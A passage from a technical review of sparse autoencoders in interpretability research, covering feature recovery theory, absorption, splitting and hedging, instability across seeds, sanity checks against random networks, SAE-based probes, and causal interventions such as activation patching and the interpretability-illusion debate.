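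Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. The first prediction is that common features found by a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs.

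SAEs trained on different data should also share the features common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across datasets, compared with at most 15% of principal components. Large SAEs should recover broad and narrow categories together. On labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the two largest SAE sizes had the best average recovery at every level.

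These tests are useful because they could have failed, but they are better evidence for stability than for correctness. Every SAE trained on the French recipes would learn the same merged direction, which would count as a perfect match. The threshold is also loose, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in these spaces would almost never be that close, so chance does not explain the matches. But matched latents may still be different mixtures of the same features. The paper leaves the residual stream, where most SAE research takes place, for later work.

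### What the best autoencoder recovers

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They study SAEs that use the same weights for encoding and decoding, with no biases or sparsity penalty. They derive that the true directions are an optimal solution if the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons. Even then, the latents can have the wrong values.

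In one of their examples, three features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the activation is h = (0.5, 0.2). The optimal SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the second feature, the strongest, look weaker than the first and removes the third. No read-out could recover the original values without further information, because features with values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. The directions are known and correct, and the failure is in recovering the values along them.

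Cui and colleagues prove that if no two directions have a positive inner product, the true directions are optimal and recover all values in the limit of extreme sparsity, where the probability that a feature is inactive approaches 1. They state that this solution is also unique when there are as many latents as features.

Extreme sparsity means that an input almost never has two active features. With 200 independent features that are each inactive 99% of the time, only 31% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can have inner products that are all zero or negative. The paper's simulation has 200 features in 20 dimensions, so some pairs must violate the condition.

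Accurate reconstruction alone does not single out one set of features. Suppose four features lie along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Four ReLU latents along these directions reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. The same four latents would do so after any rotation, however sparse the features are. A sparsity penalty would favor the true directions in this case. For h = (1, 0), the true directions need one latent with value 1, while directions rotated by 45 degrees need two latents whose values sum to about 1.41.

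Tang and colleagues report a result more favourable to SAEs. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), they show that only the true features minimise an approximate loss, which is valid when the features are sufficiently sparse.

Cui and colleagues propose a remedy for features that are not sparse enough. Their reweighted SAE gives less weight to the reconstruction error in coordinates that mix many features. Since the mixing is unknown, they use variance to estimate it, assuming that a coordinate with high variance mixes fewer features. On artificial data with low sparsity, this reduced the error in recovering the true feature values. On the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised the score for predicting the latents' activity from written descriptions by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

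A better description score doesn't show that the latents are closer to the network's features. The method also depends on the choice of axes. If a rotation spreads every feature evenly over all the coordinates, as we might expect in a residual stream without special axes, the weights are nearly equal and the method has little effect.

### Which premises a researcher can check

Researchers can check few of these premises directly in a trained network, mostly because the premises concern the true features, which the researchers are still trying to find.

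| Premise | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|
| Differences between word vectors span all m dimensions | Fully, from the weights of the final matrix |
| Activations are sums of feature directions | In part: the error an SAE leaves may come from missing features or from non-linear storage |
| At most k features are active | Not directly: the number of active latents depends on the SAE's settings |
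| No 2k directions are linearly dependent | Only for a fitted dictionary, and usually only through stricter conditions |
| Features occur in varied combinations | Only for features that the researcher can name and label |
| Training found the best dictionary | Not in general: comparing runs shows which is better, not whether any is optimal |

Checking linear independence is difficult even for a fitted dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that finding the smallest dependent set of directions is NP-hard, so researchers rely on substitutes such as the largest overlap between two directions. These substitutes are strict; even if no overlap exceeds 0.1, the standard bound guarantees unique values only when at most five features are active. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs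 learn meet such conditions. The paper also argues that the usual one-step encoder is too simple to find the sparse solutions the theorems describe.

A researcher has more control over which features occur together, because a network accepts any input. Someone who suspects that a latent merges "French" and "recipe" can write French court rulings and English recipes and see whether the latent responds to both. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Liu (2026) showing that a researcher who can choose inputs and observe noisy outputs can recover the directions inside a sum of one-dimensional functions, even when there are more directions than dimensions. For a language model, though, the researcher must first suspect that two particular features have been merged.

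## What sparse autoencoders recover in practice

The recovery theorems describe what an ideal dictionary would contain if their premises held. One way to test those premises indirectly is to fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a network and look for signs of failure. A failure may occur because the network does not store its features as sparse sums of directions, because the SAE does not find features that are there, or because the score does not distinguish well between good and bad dictionaries.

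### The early successes

The first results were encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues found that their latents were easier to describe than neurons, principal components or random directions. Bricken and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), fitted SAEs to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and found latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal text. Templeton and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), fitted SAEs with up to 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it.

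Nobody has overturned these findings, and latents with a clear meaning are easy to find in almost any SAE, but later work has changed what researchers can conclude from them. The early papers judged latents mostly one at a time, by whether a person or a language model could describe what activates them. A latent can pass this test and still fail to activate on many inputs that fit the description, or fail to reappear when a researcher retrains the SAE. A latent can also pass when the SAE was trained on the activations of an untrained network.

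### Absorption

Some features occur only together with a more general one. Suppose a layer represents the parent feature "starts with s" along (1, 0) and the child feature "is the word short" along (0, 1), each with value 1 when present. The word "sun" then gives h = (1, 0), and "short" gives h = (1, 1). A dictionary with the true directions needs two active latents to represent "short", and their values add up to 2.

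Suppose the child's direction is (1, 1) instead, so that it includes the parent's share. Then "short" needs only one latent, with value 1, and nothing changes for "sun". Reconstruction is still exact for both words, but the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1. If every direction must have length one, the child's direction is (0.71, 0.71) and the penalty is 1.41, still below 2. An ordinary encoder can produce these latents in one step, with ReLU(h₁ − h₂) for the parent and 1.41 × ReLU(h₂) for the child. Training also favours this solution in SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their sum, because one latent replaces two.

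*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" for a failure it found in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. One latent seems to detect words that start with "s", but it is not active on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction contains part of the direction that a linear probe uses to detect the initial "s".

Absorption is hard to notice because nearly everything that activates the parent's latent fits the description "words that start with s". Neither the latent's top examples nor its description score reveals the s-words that fail to activate it. Someone who used the latent as a detector would miss "short" and any other s-words that have latents of their own.

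The linear probe still finds the letter in "short", so the network stores the parent feature as usual. The error comes from the training objective, on which the absorbing dictionary scores better than the true one. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof that the best dictionary for two such features has one direction for the parent and one for the sum of both. In the previous section, the data didn't determine the direction for "dog" because every dog is a pet. Here the sparsity penalty resolves the same ambiguity, but it favours the wrong direction.

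### Splitting, hedging and the width of the dictionary

When researchers fit a larger dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a single broader one. Researchers call this splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' small transformer, a single latent for base64 text became three in a larger dictionary.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a layer represents base64 text made of letters along (0.96, 0.28) and base64 text made of digits along (0.96, −0.28). If a dictionary has one latent for both, its best direction is (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of about 0.08. With two latents, it can give each kind its own direction and remove the error. It could also remove the error by keeping (1, 0) for what the two kinds share and adding latents for the difference, but each input would then need two active latents whose values add up to 1.24 instead of 1. The sparsity penalty grows with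 this sum, so it favours the split even if later layers use only the shared part.

Splitting is less clearly a failure than absorption, because the network in this example does represent the two kinds of text differently. But the dictionary's size determines the level of detail. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) also fitted a second SAE to the directions of the first one's latents. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Absorption would predict this, since texts about Einstein are nearly always about a famous scientist, and a latent for Einstein can reduce the sparsity penalty by including what the "scientist" and "famous person" latents would otherwise contribute. The result is therefore strong evidence against treating latents as indivisible units, but weaker evidence about whether the network has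 a separate feature for Einstein.

Hedging has the opposite cause, too few latents. Suppose one latent is active exactly when a feature with direction w₁ has the value 1, and the dictionary has no latent for a second feature with the perpendicular direction w₂. The second feature equals 1 on half of the inputs that have the first and on a tenth of the others. Most SAEs add a constant vector to the reconstruction, and the best constant here includes 0.1w₂. The best vector for the latent to add is then w₁ + 0.4w₂, where 0.4 is the difference between the two rates. Including 0.4w₂ lowers the mean squared error on inputs with the first feature from 0.41 to 0.25 but tilts the latent's direction about 22 degrees away from w₁. If the two features were uncorrelated, the rates would be equal and there would be no tilt.

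Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described this effect in *Feature Hedging* (2025). A wider dictionary reduces hedging because the second feature can get its own latent. But it also creates more latents for specific words, each of which can absorb part of its parent features. Both faults come from the method, and changing the width alone reduces one while worsening the other.

### Different seeds, different latents

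The latents an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 131,072 latents each on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, using different random seeds. The two SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. These were TopK SAEs with k = 64, which set all but the 64 largest latents on each input to zero. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, defined as a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other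 SAEs. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

These figures are consistent with the earlier 30% because they depend on several choices, including what to count. The average of 75% and the stable share of 52% come from the same 96 runs, but only the average is comparable to an overlap between two SAEs. The type of SAE also makes a large difference, as these results for the same layer and dictionary size show. JumpReLU, one of the types, sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

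| SAE type | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |

Agreement also falls when the matching threshold rises and usually increases with depth in GPT-2. With longer training, the unstable share falls, then levels off at about 8% by ten billion tokens. The matching procedure hardly matters. Paulo and Belrose paired latents one to one. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a match, but switching to one-to-one pairs left their matched set almost unchanged. The rest of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the larger model, the different part of the network and a dictionary eight times as wide, which has room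 for many more rare features.

Researchers can also match latents by activity instead of direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares how strongly latents are active on the same text. The two criteria can disagree because the data may determine when the "dog" feature is active without determining its direction. In that study's small example with five seeds, the choice of seeds added about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of documents, so comparing only two SAEs can easily mislead.

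### What the unstable latents have in common

In GPT-2, the latents that fail to reappear (unstable latents) are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mention substrings 39% of the time, as in "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often respond to phrases or related words. Gerasimov and colleagues also deleted latents from the reconstruction, four unstable ones for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

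The directions of unstable latents have something in common across seeds, which suggests that these latents are not just noise. A classifier trained to pick out the unstable directions in one SAE works about equally well on another, with an F1 score of around 0.7. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also account for other SAEs' unstable latents nearly as well as for its own. So different runs seem to divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

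The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and 20 more shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The theory predicts this, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness theorems don't apply. An SAE has similar freedom in where it places latents that tile a curve, like those for the character count.

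GPT-2 is a less extreme case. Its unstable latents span an effective 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, against about 80% for the stable ones, so they are not confined to a small subspace. Two subspaces that each fill more than half of a space also overlap substantially by chance. The classifier is therefore better evidence for shared structure, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism explains every unstable latent. Where it does apply, the instability arises partly because we are asking for directions that the activations don't determine. For example, if the activations determine only a plane, no training method can find the right directions within it.

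Researchers should therefore compare subspaces as well as single latents. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that the initial weights and the form of the penalty will affect agreement on subspaces much less than agreement on single directions. Pooling several runs helps with single directions. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the ones that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, the new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents.

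### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the latents got description scores similar to those from trained transformers. A random network still receives real text, and its activations still uniquely identify the prompt, so a latent that responds to one word or a group of similar words can have an accurate description. The description score only measures whether a latent has a simple trigger, so a high score doesn't show that the network learned to represent that trigger.

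Agreement across seeds does better on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply over a wide range of matching thresholds, even though many of the latents still had high description scores. Repeated training is therefore a useful check before interpreting a latent. But it cannot detect an error that every run makes, and absorption may well be one, since the training objective rewards it regardless of seed.

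### Directions that hardly move

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the SAE's other parameters. In another, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at or above 0.8. In a third, they fixed the encoder's directions. The table gives averages over three seeds for SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best latent for a concept, and the editing score measures how well changing only the latents alters one fact about an entity without altering others.

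| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The near-random decoder also got a mean description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

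That conclusion seems right, but a decoder kept near its starting point is less random than its name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. If that component points along a real feature, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. So this SAE can learn a good deal within its limits, and its encoder is free to learn as well.

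The fully fixed decoder is a cleaner control, and it does much worse on explained variance and editing. In tests across layers, models and restrictions, fully trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20, so they did learn something. The most worrying result is that random directions reached a probing accuracy of 0.69. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will often correlate with a given concept, so a single latent that matches a concept is weak evidence that the whole dictionary is right.

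### Tests with a known answer

With artificial data, researchers can compare latents with the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none, though they explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

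The task is hard because, with k = 20 and d = 3,200, k ln(d/k) from the section on sparsity is about 100, which equals the number of dimensions before we include any constant. Even a perfect dictionary might not allow exact recovery of the feature values. But TopK's success on equally common features shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions, so the other three failures come from the method. TopK has no clear advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its restricted versions again scored close to the trained one.

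Plascencia used an easier ratio of features to dimensions, with 256 features in 64 dimensions and about four to eight active at a time, and trained plain SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the latents. Some of the features were children, which occur only when their parent features do. Across 200 training runs in ten settings, reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no run recovered the whole dictionary. In the best setting, an average of 3.6% of the features had a matching latent. In a set of 3,300 runs that used less compute, the best setting reached 4.6%. No run produced the absorbing latents that the two-feature proof predicts, either. The proof is about the best possible dictionary, and these SAEs apparently never came close to learning it.

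The low figure depends partly on the matching threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.95. At 0.90, about 13% of the features in the best original setting would count as matches, and at 0.7, the threshold Gerasimov and colleagues use, more than half would. The SAEs were also far from sparse. In that same setting, about 120 of the 512 latents were active on a typical input (counting even tiny values), compared with six true features. When there are more active latents than dimensions, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activation, so accurate reconstruction isn't evidence that any particular dictionary is correct.

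Twice as much training and a different optimisation procedure made no difference. The method is again at fault, but the SAEs that researchers use on language models may not have the same problem. They have far fewer active latents than dimensions, and their training usually includes steps, which Plascencia left out, to revive latents that have stopped activating.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

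Every SAE leaves a residual, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that linear functions of the activation predict about half of the residual vector and explain more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The predictable half of the SAE's error could consist of features that have no latent yet. If the dictionary lacks feature i, the residual contains fᵢwᵢ, which a linear map can predict whenever the feature is linearly accessible. Engels and colleagues found fewer missing features in the other half, and SAEs trained on it did worse. They suggest that the SAE itself may introduce part of this error.

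An L1 penalty makes SAEs underestimate feature values. Suppose a single feature has value f, and its latent has the right direction and value z. The loss is (f − z)² + αz, where αz is the penalty, and it is lowest at z = f − α/2. With α = 1, a feature of value 2 is recorded as 1.5, however long the SAE is trained. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this shrinkage because they do not penalise the size of active latents.

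SAEs can leave a large residual even when every feature is stored linearly. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the activations were exact sums of fixed directions, without noise, and the SAEs still left about 30% of the variance unexplained. A large residual in a real network may therefore come from features stored non-linearly or from the SAE method itself. Plascencia's SAEs left almost no variance unexplained but found few of the features, so a small residual doesn't guarantee a good dictionary.

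### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need less data than one that uses the whole activation, and it should rely less on accidental correlations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. The researchers took the activation of Gemma-2-9B at the last token, selected the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and fitted a linear probe to them. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activation, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and small neural networks.

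If researchers test many methods and pick the winner on the test data, some SAE probe will win on most tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best method for each task on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Including them also did not improve average performance with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. They also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on data with wrong labels and on test inputs of a different kind from the training inputs, and the SAE probe did no better in either case.

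The latents' descriptions did help to explain one failure, in which an SAE probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. One of the probe's eight latents responded to mentions of living rooms, and another to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, by 0.024. An ordinary probe doesn't come with descriptions of its parts, although Kantamneni and colleagues could get many of the same insights about their datasets without SAEs.

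Some other studies report better results for SAE probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that these studies differ in how they combine tokens, select latents and choose baselines. SAE probes that combine all the tokens of a text do well against an ordinary probe that uses only the last token, but their advantage shrinks when the ordinary probe can also use every token.

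SAEs have since had to compete with stronger probes. On the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a median AUC of 0.944 for logistic regression and 0.969 for probes that use attention to combine tokens. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type of SAE that clearly beats older ones on a standard benchmark, but its advantage on the 113 tasks is marginal.

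An ordinary probe can outperform a probe trained on SAE latents for two reasons. The concept may not correspond to a few of the network's features, in which case even correct latents could be the wrong inputs for the task. Or the SAE may lose information that the activation contains. Artificial data help separate these explanations because their features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of such data, reproduces the poor results that SAE probes get on language models, so SAE probes can perform poorly even when every concept is a feature.

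The one-step encoder may be part of the problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example with three features. The training data contain the first and second together, and the second and third together, but never the first and third. Even an SAE trained with the true feature values fails on the missing pair, while an optimisation that searches for sparse values on each input recovers all three features. Better inference might therefore close some of the gap without changing the network.

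A second criticism came from *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting concepts and at steering, which means changing activations so that the model writes about a chosen topic. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that SAEs can steer much better if researchers choose and name the latents with labelled data instead of relying on automatic descriptions. Their SAEs steer almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, though prompting the model still works better.

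The reply suggests that some of the poor steering results came from badly labelled latents rather than bad directions. It does not address the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested probes and already chose latents with labelled data. Choosing latents this way also gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is that they find features without labels. A researcher who has labels for a concept can fit an ordinary probe, so the strongest remaining reason to use an SAE is to find concepts that nobody has thought to label.

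## Whether the network uses what can be read from it

A probe or a well-described latent can show that a property is readable from an activation, but not that the network uses it. Later layers apply fixed weights to the activation, and the property may lie along a direction that has no effect on the result. To show that the network uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene on it inside the network.

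### Features that training never put there

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights already makes many features readable. The inputs are yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once. Each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of them, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. If the layer is wide enough, a linear read-out can almost certainly recover the AND of every pair of inputs to within a chosen error ε. The required width grows roughly as 1/ε², and only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs.

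To read the AND of two features a and b, sort the neurons into two groups. In one group the weights for a and b have the same sign, and in the other they have opposite signs. The read-out is the first group's average output minus the second's. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is active:

- If only a is active, both groups average 0.40, because the weight for b makes no difference. The read-out is 0.
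- If both are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. The groups average 0.80 and 0.33, and the read-out is 0.47.

Multiplying these values by 2.1 turns them into 0 and 1. With 10,000 neurons, chance variation adds an error of about 0.03. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, and the same neurons are used for all of them, although nobody trained the layer to compute any of them.

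The exclusive or of a and b equals a + b − 2(a AND b), so it is readable too whenever a and b are. Marks reported in 2024 that probes can read the exclusive or of arbitrary concepts in language models, and Hänni and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain that result. They warn that an SAE latent, too, may describe a direction that no later layer uses.

The theorem doesn't show that trained networks leave such features unused. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task, treats the read-out as a stand-in either for a researcher's probe or for later layers that need many of the ANDs. Probing this layer cannot show whether later layers have suitable weights.

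### Three interventions on one network

Researchers mostly use three interventions to test for causal use. Ablation removes a direction's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds a multiple of the direction. Activation patching copies a value from one input to another. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store one component's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location. To patch a single unit direction v from input A into input B, the researcher replaces h_B with

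h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network with an input x and three hidden neurons, h = (x, 0, x). The network's output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Suppose x is 1 for French text and 0 for English. The table gives the output after each intervention.

| Neuron | Can a probe read x from it? | Ablated on French text (normally 1) | Raised by 1 on English text (normally 0) | Patched from French into English text (normally 0) |
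|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | No | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| h₃ | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every intervention distinguishes h₁ from h₃, which a probe cannot do. Steering, however, is weak evidence of use. Raising h₂ has the largest effect, even though h₂ is zero on every input and so carries no information about the language. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not whether the network ever varies it.

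Failed steering is also hard to interpret. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to GPT-2's activations barely changed its output, perhaps because later layers correct small errors. A larger change to the same feature might have had an effect.

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a direction for the inputs tested. It can miss a feature that the network uses, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss of an earlier one. It can also push the activation to a value that no input produces, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the feature. Patching a whole component avoids this problem within the component, because the network computed the inserted activation on another input. A patch has an effect only if the component differs between the two inputs and also influences the output, so patching is usually the most informative of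 the three. Patching only one direction partly loses this advantage.

### A change through a dormant pathway

Suppose a researcher patches the toy network along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. French text has a value of 0.71 along v, and English text has 0. Giving the English activation the French value changes it to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output becomes 1, the same as after patching h₃. But in normal operation, the output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ never varies.

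Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction v combines a disconnected direction, along which the activations differ between the inputs without affecting the output, with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but along which the activations do not differ. Patching along v turns part of the difference in the disconnected direction into a change in the dormant one. Ablation does not expose the problem, because removing v from the French activation leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0, so v looks necessary as well.

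Feedforward blocks are especially prone to this. They typically have about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the block's output. When an earlier component sends a feature to a later one through the residual stream, the neurons of a block between them will probably vary with the feature along one of these disconnected directions, and some other combination of neurons can write the feature's direction into the stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect most such blocks to contain an illusory direction. They consider patching in the residual stream less risky.

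They looked for the effect in GPT-2 with sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Using gradient descent, they found a direction in one feedforward block that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the block contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same information, and confirmed its role with experiments on the components that write to it and read from it. In a separate experiment, they showed that some edits to a model's weights are nearly equivalent to patches along one direction. This could explain why such edits can change a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it.

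### How far the reply succeeds

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, and they think these directions reflect how the network distributes information.

Much of Wu and colleagues' argument concerns the test for an illusion, which splits the direction v into a part that the following weights ignore and a remainder, then patches along the remainder alone. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. They apply the test to h₃, the neuron that carries the signal. The part of h₃'s direction that the output weights use is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives an output of 0.2 instead of 1, so the test wrongly classifies h₃'s direction as illusory.

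The same calculation for the suspect direction v gives 0.4, so v scores as less illusory than h₃ on this test. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder to length one, which they expect to increase the loss for h₃. In this network, rescaling removes the loss for both h₃ and v, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. The test therefore fails to separate the two cases with or without rescaling.

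The reply also questions the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the directions in feedforward blocks made the model choose the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, while the unmodified model solves 91.6% of the sentences. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how much the patch narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. This objection seems right, because a patch that rarely changes the answer is a poor example of a convincing but false explanation.

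Despite this reply, a researcher who finds such a direction may still draw the wrong conclusion about how the network normally operates, and Wu and colleagues agree that such directions are probably common in feedforward blocks. Comparing the result with that of a larger patch helps avoid this mistake. Patching h₁ and h₂ together from French into English gives (1, 0, 0) and an output of 0, whereas patching only v gives an output of 1. When patching part of a component has an effect that patching the whole component lacks, the smaller patch has probably opened a pathway that the network does not normally use.

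Even this comparison can be interpreted another way. The toy network's output can be written as x − x + x, where the pathways through h₁ and h₂ are both real but always cancel. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many blocks contain perfectly cancelling pathways. Wu and colleagues see nothing wrong with describing one computation in several ways. The difference hardly matters for controlling the output, but if the goal is to know which parts the network relies on, h₃ already explains everything that the pathways through h₁ and h₂ do.

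### Latents that match a feature and stay silent

Interventions can also reveal faults in a dictionary. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model that represents 22 features well in eight dimensions. He paired each feature with the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, and counted 0.90 or above as a match. He then activated one feature at a time, set its paired latent to zero and measured the effect on the toy model's output.

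In a well-trained SAE with four active latents per input, all 22 features had a match. Two of the matching latents were never active when their feature was present, so setting them to zero changed nothing, even though their cosine similarities were above 0.999. For a deliberately degraded SAE with 13 active latents, the abstract reports silent latents for up to 77% of the matched features. This overstates the result, because the figure comes from 17 silent latents among all 22 best pairs, and Bal names only one of the 17 as above the 0.90 threshold. When he repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic procedure, 18 features had a match and three of the matching latents were silent.

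The silent latents in the good SAE occur because the toy model stores some features, such as 1 and 8, in opposite directions. One latent points along feature 1, so it also matches feature 8 if the sign is ignored, but the encoder's ReLU keeps it at zero for feature 8. Forcing the latent to a negative value raises feature 8's output with little effect on the other outputs, but the SAE itself never produces negative values.

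These two failures therefore result partly from the scoring rule, and a rule that took the sign into account would not have treated them as matches. Bal also tested only the best match for each feature, so another latent may respond to feature 8. The toy model reconstructs the feature well, so a silent latent does not mean that the feature is unused. But someone who monitors a feature through its matched latent may never see it. In a small check on a published SAE for GPT-2, seven of 83 concepts passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven latents was silent, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.

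### Any network, any algorithm

A stronger claim than the use of one feature is that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The usual evidence is the swapping test from the first section, which any network can pass for any algorithm if the matching may use any invertible map. The proof by Sutter and colleagues has five premises:

- The possible inputs are countable. This holds for text, because every prompt is a finite string of tokens.
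- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer. For transformers, the earlier result that different prompts almost surely produce different activations supports this.
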